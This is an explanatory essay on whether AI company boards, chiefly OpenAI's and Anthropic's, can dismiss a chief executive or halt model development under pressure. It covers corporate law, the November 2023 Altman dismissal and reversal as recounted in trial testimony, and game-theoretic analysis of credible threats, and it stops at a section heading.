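# Can a board use its power to remove a chief executive or halt AI development under heavy social pressure?

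## What boards can remove or halt, and what pressure they face

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have written a public mission into their founding documents and given a board, a committee or a trust the legal power to defend it. Most of the evidence comes from two companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Removal power is the right to dismiss a chief executive or replace directors, and halt power is the right to stop or delay a model's training, internal use or release. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days, which made it a practical question whether anyone would use these powers against the wishes of staff, investors and the public.

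### What a board does, and who can remove it

A board of directors is the small group legally in charge of a company. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, so Delaware's rules matter most here. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a corporation's business under the board's direction unless the company's charter says otherwise. Directors decide by a majority of those present, and a majority of the whole board is normally a quorum. On a board of seven, a quorum is then four directors, so three votes can be enough. The board may also delegate most of its powers to a committee, which can have just one member.

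Directors seldom manage anything day to day, but they choose the chief executive, who hires and manages everybody else. *The Delaware Way*, a state explainer, counts hiring and firing executives among a board's ordinary business decisions. Unless the charter gives them the right to remove officers, stockholders who want a chief executive removed or reinstated have to work through the board. *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a 2015 case in which a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers, because it would keep directors from "one of their most important functions".

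Stockholders can change the board. Holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove any director without giving a reason, although they usually need a cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Directors cannot remove each other. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 ruling that only shareholders can remove a director. Under a statutory exception that matters a great deal for AI companies, if a charter gives one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A company can create such a class and give the shares to a mission guardian, meaning a person or body that investors do not choose and that can put the mission above profit.

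Directors owe the company loyalty and care. Loyalty rules out using the post for personal gain, and care means making informed decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a director who meets both duties, even if the decision turns out badly. Courts usually find a breach of the duty of care only when a director was grossly negligent, and a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness altogether. A director who votes to dismiss a chief executive after an honest look at the facts therefore has little to fear from a judge, and the pressures that might deter such a director come from outside the courts.

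A halt for the public's sake is harder to justify legally in a conventional company. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors there may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially. A board could defend a halt as a way to avoid lawsuits or losing customers, but not on the grounds of public safety alone. AI companies have turned to other legal forms partly for that reason.

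### Nonprofit parent, public benefit corporation, purpose trust

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Under California law it cannot distribute profits to anyone, its assets belong irrevocably to its charitable purpose, and the state's attorney general oversees it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. A nonprofit that controls a for-profit company is called a nonprofit parent. OpenAI has one, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the structure OpenAI announced in October 2025, the foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation held only 26 per cent of the shares at that point, against Microsoft's 27 per cent, so its control rests on special voting rights. Only the foundation can appoint directors, but it is not the only party that can dismiss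 them, according to the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so a foundation vote to replace that whole board would mostly be a vote on the foundation's own directors.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The term causes confusion because in California it means a nonprofit.

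The duty leaves directors wide discretion. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Only stockholders, not the intended beneficiaries, can sue to enforce the duty. Those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

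Delaware's courts first ruled on these duties in July 2026. Investors had put money into a struggling public benefit corporation on terms that would lift their stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent, and other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. The court dismissed the claims. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a disinterested, informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". That protection would presumably cover a board that halts a dangerous model and also one that sees the same evidence and allows the release. The form permits a halt but does not require one. A company can also leave the form fairly easily, since Delaware in 2020 dropped its rule that a supermajority of stockholders must approve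 a conversion.

A purpose trust adds an "enforcer", who has a reason to care what the board decides. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can take them to court. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Delaware allows purpose trusts. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, in force since August 2025, the trust document or a court names the enforcer, who can hold the trustees to the goal.

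Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is of this type. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design it as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Only the company and groups of its larger, longer-standing stockholders can enforce the trust, so the trustees answer in court to the parties they are meant to check. A large enough majority of stockholders can also rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent, under an override clause that some writers call a "kill switch".

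### Removing a person and halting a model

Any ordinary board can already remove the chief executive or halt AI development, since it directs the business. These two powers require very different things of whoever uses them, as the answers to four questions show.

To dismiss a chief executive, a board needs a vote, a letter and someone willing to run the company the next morning. Halting AI development requires more people to cooperate, because everyone who trains, tests, deploys and sells the model has to stop for as long as the order stands, including those who think the order is a mistake.

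Removing a chief executive has an immediate and visible effect, because the executive loses authority as soon as the vote takes effect. The visible effect of halting AI development is a delay. The benefit of a halt is that it prevents harm, which nobody can observe, and the halt looks less necessary with each week that passes without an incident.

A board can later rehire a chief executive it removed or release a model it delayed, but staff who left may not return and a rival may have taken the lead. Reversibility still favours a halt, because a company may be unable to undo the harm from a model it should have held back.

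Dismissing a chief executive obviously harms one person, who has a reputation and friends, while halting AI development harms many customers, investors and employees who own shares. Each of them loses less than a dismissed chief executive does, but their losses grow the longer the halt lasts.

A dismissal is most at risk in the first few days, while a halt has to survive for months. The legal authority for each can also differ. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus spells out the trust's right to appoint and remove directors, but does not clearly state who has the last word on releasing a dangerous model. A guardian with only removal power must act through others. It replaces directors, the new directors instruct or replace the chief executive, and the staff then comply or refuse.

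### Formal and effective authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. Its first example is a board and its management. In the paper's model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate but often knows too little to want to.

Suppose the board informs itself about the options with probability *E*. It then picks its favourite, worth *B* to it. Otherwise it depends on management, which is informed with probability *e* and proposes its own favourite, worth αB to the board on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests agree. The board's expected payoff is

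*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of finding out.

Management in effect decides when it has mastered the facts and the board has not. If the board masters the facts with probability *E* and management with probability *e*, this happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If a part-time board masters the facts one time in five and management does so nine times in ten, management in effect decides 72 per cent of the time, even though the board keeps all its rights.

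The uninformed board approves management's proposal because the average proposal is better than doing nothing (α > 0). If the board came to think the average proposal was harmful, it would do better to refuse, and its lack of information would then be a reason to halt. An ill-informed board's response to a risky release therefore depends heavily on how much it trusts the people proposing it.

Aghion and Tirole also worked out what shifts control from superiors to subordinates. An overloaded superior checks less. The sooner a product will be obsolete, the more likely a superior is to approve it without checking, and a company racing its rivals puts its board under the same time pressure. When several superiors share the benefit of checking, each may leave the work to the others.

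The basic model leaves out disobedience. Subordinates never quit, because no decision leaves them worse off than quitting would. The paper notes that quitting becomes a natural part of the model once a superior's decision can seriously harm subordinates. It also quotes an older definition by Herbert Simon, under which a worker accepts a boss's orders only within a certain range, the "area of acceptance". A dismissal or a halt can easily fall outside that range. From here on, effective authority therefore means being able to get a decision carried out and keep it in force, as well as knowing enough to make it.

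### Who can push, and what they can withhold

Social pressure is the cost that other people's disapproval or withdrawal imposes on those who decide. Each source of it can withhold something different.

- Staff can withhold their work. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, as Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, recount.
- Investors can withhold the next round of money. Fan and Nguyen add that venture investors usually obtain board seats and vetoes over major decisions, and that new investors in a failing start-up may insist on a new board.
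- Commercial partners can withhold computing power, customers or a distribution channel. They can also make other people's threats cheaper to carry out: Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff jobs.
- Fellow directors can withhold votes, information and goodwill. They cannot expel a colleague, but they can outvote one, and the chief executive is often among them.
- The press can withhold a good name, which matters to directors whose main careers lie elsewhere.
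- Government can withhold approval. OpenAI's restructuring depended on the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

Stockholders have a legal right to vote directors out. Employees and journalists have no vote and can influence directors only through what the directors fear losing.

Pressure can also push towards caution. In late 2024, OpenAI explored a plan to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Researchers and legal scholars wrote to the two attorneys general in protest, and in May 2025, after talks with both offices, the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). Employees can also threaten to leave over a release they think is reckless. If a board halts a model during a public outcry, its decision is poor evidence of how it would act if the public opposed a halt.

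### The question in exact form

Let *C* be the conditions under which the power's own terms, or the mission it protects, call for action. Let *A* mean that the board acts, and *L* that its action stays in force for as long as those conditions hold. The chance that the power works when needed is then P(*A* | *C*) × P(*L* | *A*, *C*). If a board has a 60 per cent chance of acting when *C* holds, and its action then has a 50 per cent chance of staying in force, the power protects the mission in 30 per cent of the cases where it is needed.

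The question is how likely a board is to act when the conditions for using its power are met (*C*), and how likely its action is to last. A board that has never dismissed anyone may never have had cause to, so its inaction alone proves nothing. If a board reverses a decision because it discovers that the conditions were never met, it has corrected a mistake, and the calculation excludes that case. Directors expect pressure before they vote and face it afterwards, and those who expect to give way later have less reason to act at all.

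## OpenAI in November 2023: a dismissal reversed in five days

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back late the following Tuesday. The directors said almost nothing publicly about their reasons at the time, and most of the evidence about those reasons comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and supplied much of its early money, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and lawyers on both sides questioned witnesses at length about the dismissal.

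Six of the people closest to the events have described them under oath, and none is a neutral witness. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted for the dismissal and lost their board seats over it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, voted for it and then changed sides. He now runs another AI company but still owns OpenAI shares. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he valued them at about $7 billion. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, also has her own start-up. Altman was a defendant, and Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, another defendant. They largely agree about what happened but disagree about why. Text messages from the time are often better evidence than the testimony, because the people who sent them were not writing for a jury.

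### Six directors, four votes

In 2023 all of OpenAI answered to the board of a nonprofit. The nonprofit had no stockholders, so its directors chose and removed one another. Three of the six directors that November worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman. The others were Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

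Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year. He held off proposing it because he thought it would fail, according to his October 2025 testimony in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons. That left a board of six, so Sutskever and the three outside directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman if all four agreed.

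The remaining directors had meanwhile been arguing about who should join them. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) prints extracts from Toner's deposition about the dispute. The board had considered several AI safety specialists, but Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups, and Toner agreed that he had dragged his feet and helped to deadlock the discussion. In April 2023 Altman also suggested that D'Angelo should step down, citing a conflict of interest over a Quora product that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner thought this was an excuse and that Altman really objected to D'Angelo's more active oversight. If Toner was right, a struggle over the board's majority was under way months before the board voted on whether to remove Altman.

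### The complaint against Altman

Toner testified that no single event caused the dismissal. The directors spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as reported by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley was more specific. In the extracts Heath prints, a lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had played a part:

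- Altman delayed the addition of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told directors that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then its most advanced model.
- He did not tell them about a test release of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a review by the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft.
- He did not tell them in advance about the release of ChatGPT.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
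- He claimed that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety board review.

The lawyer supplied the wording, and McCauley mostly just answered yes. Other witnesses support parts of the list. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the whole board "voiced extreme concern" about that release, though she now works for a Musk company and has children with Musk. Murati said under oath that Altman had falsely claimed a model had legal clearance to bypass the safety board, according to a summary in Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*.

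Three of the six incidents concern safety reviews. The directors claimed that they could not find out whether products were dangerous, not that any particular product was. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed board defers to managers it trusts, but these directors had stopped believing what management told them. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about trusting the chief executive's word (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman rejected the charge at trial and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

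### Preparing in secret

The main document in the case against Altman was a 52-page memo by Sutskever. He wrote it because the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. It opened by charging that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in a self-deleting email. He told the lawyers that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

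Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever largely relied on her word for the episodes he had not witnessed. The memo repeated an account of why Altman had left his previous job running the start-up investor Y Combinator. Murati had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap or speak to the company lawyer whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. Asked why he had not approached the people the memo named, he said it had not occurred to him, and he could not recall the directors discussing it. By 2025 he thought second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

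The board's public statement described "a deliberative review process", but Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". Secrecy also contributed. If the directors had interviewed a dozen employees about Altman, he would probably have heard of it, and they thought he would then stop them. By keeping quiet they protected their ability to hold the vote, but they voted without tested evidence or allies.

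Sutskever also misjudged the staff. A newspaper had reported that he expected them to cheer. He denied this, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". His vote is weak evidence that a director will act against heavy pressure, because he did not expect that pressure.

### Friday to Sunday

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day, stating that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the board's work, and that the directors no longer had confidence in him. The announcement included no example. Brockman lost the chairmanship and his board seat but was to stay on as an employee.

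He resigned that same day. By the evening three more people were leaving, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". The board had no comparable message. Hundreds of employees showed their support for Altman online, many with the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

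Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Nadella testified that he asked directors for specifics and got no clear answer, and he called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. McCauley thought that Nadella wanted the previous leadership back. People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* reports that Nadella denied demanding their return and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise a partner. Altman's messages from that Sunday fit McCauley's account a little better. In one, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new arrangement, which Altman and Nadella had told him "doesn't work".

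Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, and said she put it "even more directly than that". He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he disagreed with her in this case.

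On the Saturday or Sunday, Toner also told the board about a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, who were excited about the idea but raised practical problems, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. This account rests on Sutskever's memory, and he gave it in response to OpenAI's own lawyer, after a series of questions about Toner's links to Anthropic. If it is right, most of the board was more willing to give up OpenAI's independence than to reverse the dismissal.

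Murati no longer wanted to replace Altman. Her complaints about him went back at least to a list she wrote in September 2022, and Toner testified that they had materially advanced the board's own concerns. But Murati now wanted him to remain chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared "the company completely blowing up", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. By Toner's account, Murati would serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realize that her own support would have legitimized it.

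On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch and an outsider to OpenAI. It also told staff that it "firmly stands by its decision as the only path" to defend the mission, and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its supervision. In the early hours Murati texted Altman that things looked "very bad", and that the directors had taken her through all their reasons and were convinced. Altman was puzzled because, by his account, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". At least some directors had evidently been negotiating while the board's official position stayed the same.

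### The letter and Sutskever's change of side

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group. Nadella had also offered to take on every OpenAI employee. He testified that he feared a mass exit and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

The offer removed much of the risk of quitting, and one of the main risks had been financial. Before the dismissal, news outlets had reported that investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The turmoil put that sale in doubt. Microsoft's plan could have made up for the loss. Lightcap calculated for Altman and Nadella that paying staff for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The $25 billion averages about $32 million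 for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, although their holdings were surely very unequal.

Within days, more than 750 people, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. They wrote that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had put the company's work and mission at risk, and objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days. Murati, the first to sign, testified that employees, not Microsoft, organised the letter, according to the Particle.news summary. Some of those who signed may not have privately agreed with it.

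By Murati's account, the letter did not frighten every director. When Altman asked her whether it was time to send it, she answered that it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want Altman in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level or better AI that OpenAI was trying to build.

Sutskever was the exception. Early that Monday, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions", and he later voted to reinstate Altman, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

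Sutskever has explained his reversal consistently. In his deposition, he said he withdrew his support for the dismissal "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." At trial, he said he had signed the letter to try to save the company. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he called his support for reinstatement a "Hail Mary". He had about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, an obvious alternative motive, but he testified that he was not worried about losing them. In 2026, he still thought that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal".

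Sutskever's switch did not undo the vote. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him. But Sutskever, who had written the memo, and Murati, who had supplied most of its evidence, had now joined the people demanding that the three resign. The three could no longer point to anyone senior inside OpenAI who would defend the decision.

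### What each side got

The agreement came late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined the board as chairman. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

The departing directors won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at that point, and Altman accepted an outside investigation into the events. One of the four directors who had dismissed him would also help choose the next directors. Whether the new board was independent of Altman is disputed. McCauley testified that she had doubts about Taylor, whom Altman had earlier proposed as a director. She recalled Taylor saying that he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever said he knew of no reason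 to doubt Taylor's independence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

### The outside review and the trial

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. According to that summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted quickly, without telling important partners beforehand, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company.

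Toner and McCauley replied in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They did not withdraw their decision or apologise for it.

Sutskever's testimony closely matches the review on procedure. The review's point about safety is harder to accept as it stands, because three of the incidents McCauley confirmed involved safety reviews. The investigators may have meant that no director thought a particular product was unsafe, which would fit the testimony. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI did not publish the full report. Zilis told the court that her greatest concern about the episode was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened.

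The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal also does not show that the directors were wrong to remove him. Boards often dismiss chief executives whom they could lawfully have kept. The directors thought they could not oversee a company whose chief executive they did not believe, and reviewers can agree that they had the right to act on that judgment without deciding whether it was correct.

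The trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI also did not settle whether the board had good grounds to dismiss Altman, because the jurors were never asked. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026) or whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk had asked for Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership, so if he had won, a court could have removed Altman where the board had failed, though on different grounds.

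### Why the board gave way

One explanation is that the directors yielded to pressure, and the order of events supports it. Between Friday and Tuesday, more people refused to go along with the dismissal, but nothing in the testimony suggests that anyone learned something in Altman's favour. On Sunday night the board still called the dismissal the only path, and Toner and McCauley defended it afterwards. It is therefore hard to argue that the board reversed the decision because it discovered the charges were false.

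But the directors held out through the weekend. Despite resignations, a public campaign, and pressure from their largest investor and their own executives, they appointed a new chief executive. If public disapproval had been enough to make them reverse the dismissal, they would probably have done so by Sunday. Then, on Monday, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, with jobs waiting for them, and Sutskever changed sides.

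This timing fits better with the view that the directors thought the company would otherwise collapse. Sutskever said this was true of him. For the other three the evidence is indirect, and some of it counts against this view, since Toner had told the executives that the company's destruction could serve the mission. Microsoft's offer considerably weakened Toner's argument. If OpenAI had fallen apart on Friday, its research might have scattered or slowed down. By Monday the likely result was that Altman and most of the staff would continue the same work inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could supervise them. If the directors had held firm, they would then have lost their company without keeping Altman away from the technology. No director is on record as having reasoned this way, but it would explain why directors unmoved by threats to the company still settled.

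It is also hard to tell whether the directors yielded to pressure or expected the company to collapse, because the threat of mass resignation both pressured them and informed them of what would happen next. Employees who signed the letter were warning the directors that the company could not survive their decision, and were making that outcome more likely. A director who believed the letter could have given way without any concern for her own standing.

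The board had reasons it could have stated, so a third explanation, that it had no such case, is literally wrong. McCauley's six incidents would have fitted on one page, and by Murati's own account the directors went through all their reasons with her on the Sunday night. They did not publish them. Much of the evidence consisted of screenshots from Murati, who according to Toner was "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision. Publishing the case would probably have exposed her as a source, and some of it would have rested on unchecked reports. Nadella, Murati and the staff all complained about the missing explanation or the process. A full statement on Friday might have changed little, since Murati heard the reasons and signed the letter anyway, though she also had more to lose than most employees if the reasons were published.

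The best-documented explanation for the reversal is that the board handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever, Murati, Nadella and WilmerHale all criticised the process, though they had little else in common. The directors appointed an interim chief executive without securing her support, and publicly made a serious accusation against Altman without giving an example. They apparently had no plan for how Microsoft or the staff would react. These mistakes explain why the revolt was so fast and so large, but not why the board reversed the decision, because a board can handle a dismissal badly and still refuse to reverse it.

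These explanations are largely compatible. The board handled the dismissal badly and did not state its case, which led staff to revolt. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave credible, and the directors had little to gain by holding on if they might lose the company to Microsoft. On this reading, fear of disapproval mattered less than the usual account suggests. That is little comfort to anyone relying on a board, because the staff of any leading AI company could make the same threat as long as a competitor was willing to hire them.

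It is less clear how far the case applies to a halt. The directors replaced one person without ordering anyone to stop training or selling a model, and nearly the whole staff still refused to accept the decision. Staff who opposed a halt could defeat it directly by continuing the work under another employer, an option OpenAI's staff also had in 2023. But a halt need not antagonize a popular chief executive. Much of the revolt was about loyalty to Altman and anger at how the board had treated him, and a board that delayed a model with the chief executive's support would face neither.

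## When a threat to remove or halt is believed

A board's power to remove a chief executive or halt AI development is credible if others expect the board to use it when its conditions are met and to keep the decision in force afterwards. OpenAI's board took Sam Altman back five days after removing him, and a chief executive who watched that happen might reasonably conclude that a board's removal power is nothing to fear. Someone who expects to lose their job for skipping a safety review will probably hold the review, so the board won't need to dismiss anyone. If nobody expects the board to act, it has to rely on using the power.

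### Reasoning back from the backlash

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, test a threat by backward induction. They work out what the person making the last decision would do, then move back one decision at a time, treating the later choices as known. A threat is credible if, when the time came, carrying it out would still be the best choice for whoever made it, regardless of how sincerely they meant it beforehand.

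A dismissal involves at least three decisions. The chief executive decides whether to bypass the board, for instance by releasing a model without an agreed review. The board then decides whether to dismiss the chief executive. If it does, staff and investors revolt, and the board decides whether to hold firm. If the directors would not think holding firm was worth the harm to themselves, they would reverse any dismissal. If a reversed dismissal is also worse than none, the board does better not to dismiss, and a chief executive who foresees this has no reason to wait for the review.

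A threat to halt development is harder to make credible than a threat to remove the chief executive, because the directors must decide again every week whether to maintain the halt. If each week is a separate test and the board has a 95 per cent chance of maintaining the halt through any one week, it has only a 54 per cent chance of maintaining it for twelve.

### Binding oneself in advance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, credited the economist Thomas Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on people's ability to commit themselves (quoted in Myerson, 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*). *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) examines threats that nobody would want to carry out, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. People who make such threats have a reason to limit their own ability to back down.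 If the other side believes them, the threat works and they never have to carry it out.

Schelling's example is a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He would now lose $4,000 overall by paying $19,000, so he would genuinely refuse that price, and a seller who knows about the bet does best to accept $16,000. The weak point is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would free the buyer to pay more.

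A company that gives its removal power to a mission guardian does something similar. The guardian can keep to a decision that ordinary directors might reverse, because it does not answer to the people who want it reversed. But stockholders can use an override clause to get around the guardian, much as the seller can buy out the bet.

Boards more often pledge their reputation, which works only if other people know both what the board promised and what it eventually did. Schelling adds that a convincing commitment usually rests on a principle, because people can see when someone has abandoned one. OpenAI's directors gave no example of Altman's lack of candour, so outsiders could not say exactly which principle the board would abandon by taking him back.

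People may also doubt a threat that is too severe for the offence. Schelling compares this to threatening to jail people for parking too long, which would deter them if they believed it. Few chief executives would expect a board to dismiss them over one late disclosure. If dismissal is a board's only sanction, a chief executive can commit a series of small breaches, none of which seems to justify dismissal. The "pattern of behavior" that Helen Toner described at OpenAI fits this problem well.

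A board's opponents can commit themselves too. Employees who sign a public letter promising to resign will lose face if they stay. When the two sides have committed to incompatible positions, both want a way out but disagree about what it should be. Each needs an excuse to change position without appearing to surrender. An outside investigation can provide one, since directors can say they are waiting for its findings.

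### Reputation and the chain store

In 1978, Selten devised a game that seems to rule out a common reason for expecting a board to hold firm, namely that it has done so before. In the game, a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the chain store can respond by sharing the market or starting a price war.

In Kreps and Wilson's version (*Reputation and Imperfect Information*, 1982), the store gets 0 if it shares the market, −1 in a price war and more than 1 if the rival stays away. The rival gets *b* (a number between 0 and 1) if they share the market, *b* − 1, a loss, in a price war and 0 if it stays away.

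In the twentieth and last town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it would share the market with a new shop. The rival expects this and opens one. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore cannot deter the last rival, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the store never fights, whatever it threatens. Selten thought this logic was correct but did not believe sensible people would follow it.

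Kreps and Wilson found that a little doubt changes the result. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that this store likes price wars. A store that does not like them now has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even once would reveal that it does not. In their solution, a rival with *n* towns left, counting its own, stays away if it thinks the chance that the store likes price wars is greater than *b*ⁿ. If *b* is one half and the chance is 10 per cent, a rival with four towns left stays away, because *b*ⁿ is 0.0625. A rival with three left enters, because *b*ⁿ is then 0.125. In a 20-town game, the first 17 rivals would stay away.

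Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. They also found that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often. As the rivals' doubts shrink towards zero, price wars almost disappear, but the threat can still deter people.

A board considering a dismissal is usually closer to the last town than the first. It may face one such decision in a decade, and a director with a year left to serve gains little from a reputation for toughness. It decides on releases much more often. If it delays several minor releases and keeps to each delay, people may take its threat to halt a major one more seriously.

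The comparison has an important limit, because the store both pays for a price war and benefits from it, while directors who endure a revolt may leave the benefit to their successors. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman were off the board within a week. A firmer stand might have strengthened the authority of later OpenAI boards, but the directors would have had to value that authority for its own sake.

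### Time inconsistency

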